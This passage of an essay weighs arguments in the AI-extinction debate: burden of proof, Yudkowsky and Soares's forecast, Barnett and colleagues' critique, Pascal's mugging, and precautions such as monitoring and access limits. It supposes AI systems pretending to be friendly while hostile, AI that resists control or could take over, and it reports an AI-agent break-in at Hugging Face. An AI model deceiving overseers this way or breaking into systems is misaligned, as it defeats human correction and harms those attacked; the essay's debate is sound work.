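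A commenter on Astral Codex Ten used "null hypothesis football" to describe how each side treats its own view as the default. Sceptics assume there is no risk until somebody convinces them otherwise, while their opponents assume there is a risk until somebody convinces them that AI is safe.

Who should bear the burden of proof depends partly on what the answer will be used for. Suppose an engineer finds a crack in a bridge and cannot tell how deep it goes. A forecaster who knows that 98 per cent of bridges with such cracks stay up will predict that this one will too. The engineer may still close it. If closing the bridge for an inspection costs $1 million and a collapse would cost $500 million, a 2 per cent chance of collapse makes the expected loss from leaving it open $10 million. The engineer and the forecaster do not disagree, since both are using the same probability.

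Yudkowsky and Soares often argue like engineers. Kraus describes their comparisons with space probes, whose defects may appear only after launch; nuclear reactors, which can run out of control faster than people can respond; and computer security, where a defence has to hold against an intelligent attacker. These are good reasons to demand evidence of safety beforehand. But the title of their book is a forecast, and Yudkowsky told the journalist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI. A lack of proof that a space probe will work does not imply a 99.5 per cent chance that it will fail.

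Kraus calls such confidence premature, but adds that "uncertainty cuts both ways" and that even a small chance of extinction may be too high. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* suggests that even a 1 per cent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology we cannot be confident of surviving is a credible near-term risk that justifies urgent research and precautions. So Yudkowsky and Soares could be badly wrong about the 99.5 per cent and still be right to want strong precautions. But they propose an international treaty to shut down all research that could lead to superintelligence, which needs a stronger case than an inspection does.

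In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticize Yudkowsky and Soares's book for relying on parables and making no testable predictions about AI systems that come before superintelligence. They write that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, but that this is implausible without specific evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work with AI, so they have an interest in the outcome.

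As the example of a colleague's cookies shows, an outcome isn't probable just because it is possible. But people trust the cookies because colleagues have shared food many times and almost never poisoned anyone, and there is no such record for superintelligence. We would also want more evidence if the same cook supplied a million people, and a food inspector would ask to see the kitchen's records even without suspecting the cook.

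A commenter on the EA Forum version of the essay objected that Barnett and colleagues would accept only empirical evidence. They offer some themselves, saying that millions of people use AI every day and rarely, if ever, catch it plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers trained these systems to sound friendly, so what the systems say reveals little about what they want.

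How much good behaviour reveals about a system depends on how well a hostile system could pretend. Suppose a system is equally likely to be friendly or hostile, and a friendly one would pass a certain test 99 per cent of the time. A pass raises the chance that the system is friendly to 91 per cent if a hostile one would pass 10 per cent of the time, but to only 52 per cent if a hostile one would pass 90 per cent of the time. So the good behaviour of today's chatbots may be fairly strong evidence about them, but much weaker evidence about systems that are better at pretending.

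The two sides also disagree about whether people would get a second chance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a method for aligning AI has to work the first time anyone uses it on a system that could kill everyone, however well it worked on weaker ones. Barnett and colleagues expect no sharp line between the two kinds of system. They think AI will go through a stage in which, like Microsoft, it is hard to control but cannot easily take over the world, and people can notice problems and fix them. They point out that OpenAI made its models much more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 in this way.

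The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was a failure of this intermediate kind. People discovered it and could respond, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But the agents responsible came well after GPT-5, so newer systems do not always cause less trouble. Fixing problems one at a time also depends on surviving each one, and nobody knows how long the intermediate stage will last.

The engineer's standard can also go too far. If a large enough disaster justified any precaution at any probability, people could justify any demand by inventing a terrible enough story. This problem is known as Pascal's mugging, and GiveWell raised it in 2011 against supporters of the Singularity Institute who said that even an infinitesimal chance of success made its work worthwhile. One of Kruel's readers replied that many probabilities lie between near certainty and near zero, and that acting on a 20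 per cent chance is not a case of Pascal's mugging.

Kruel said he would not spend a billion dollars on deflecting asteroids if the only evidence for them was that the Earth and the Moon are big rocks, so there might be others. He thought sound arguments alone were enough "to demand further attention and research, but not much more". His position was closer to his opponents' than it sounds, because in 2011 the Singularity Institute was mainly asking for money for research.

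He also asked what precautions would achieve. Suppose one risk has a 70 per cent chance of killing everyone and people have a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving it, while another has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and people have a 1 in 10 chance of solving it. Work on the larger risk reduces the chance of extinction by 0.007 percentage points, and work on the smaller one reduces it by 1 point, about 143 times as much. Some precautions against unknown discoveries are possible even though nobody can design a specific defence against something they cannot describe. People can monitor a system, limit what it has access to and test it before giving it more power without knowing what it might come up with.
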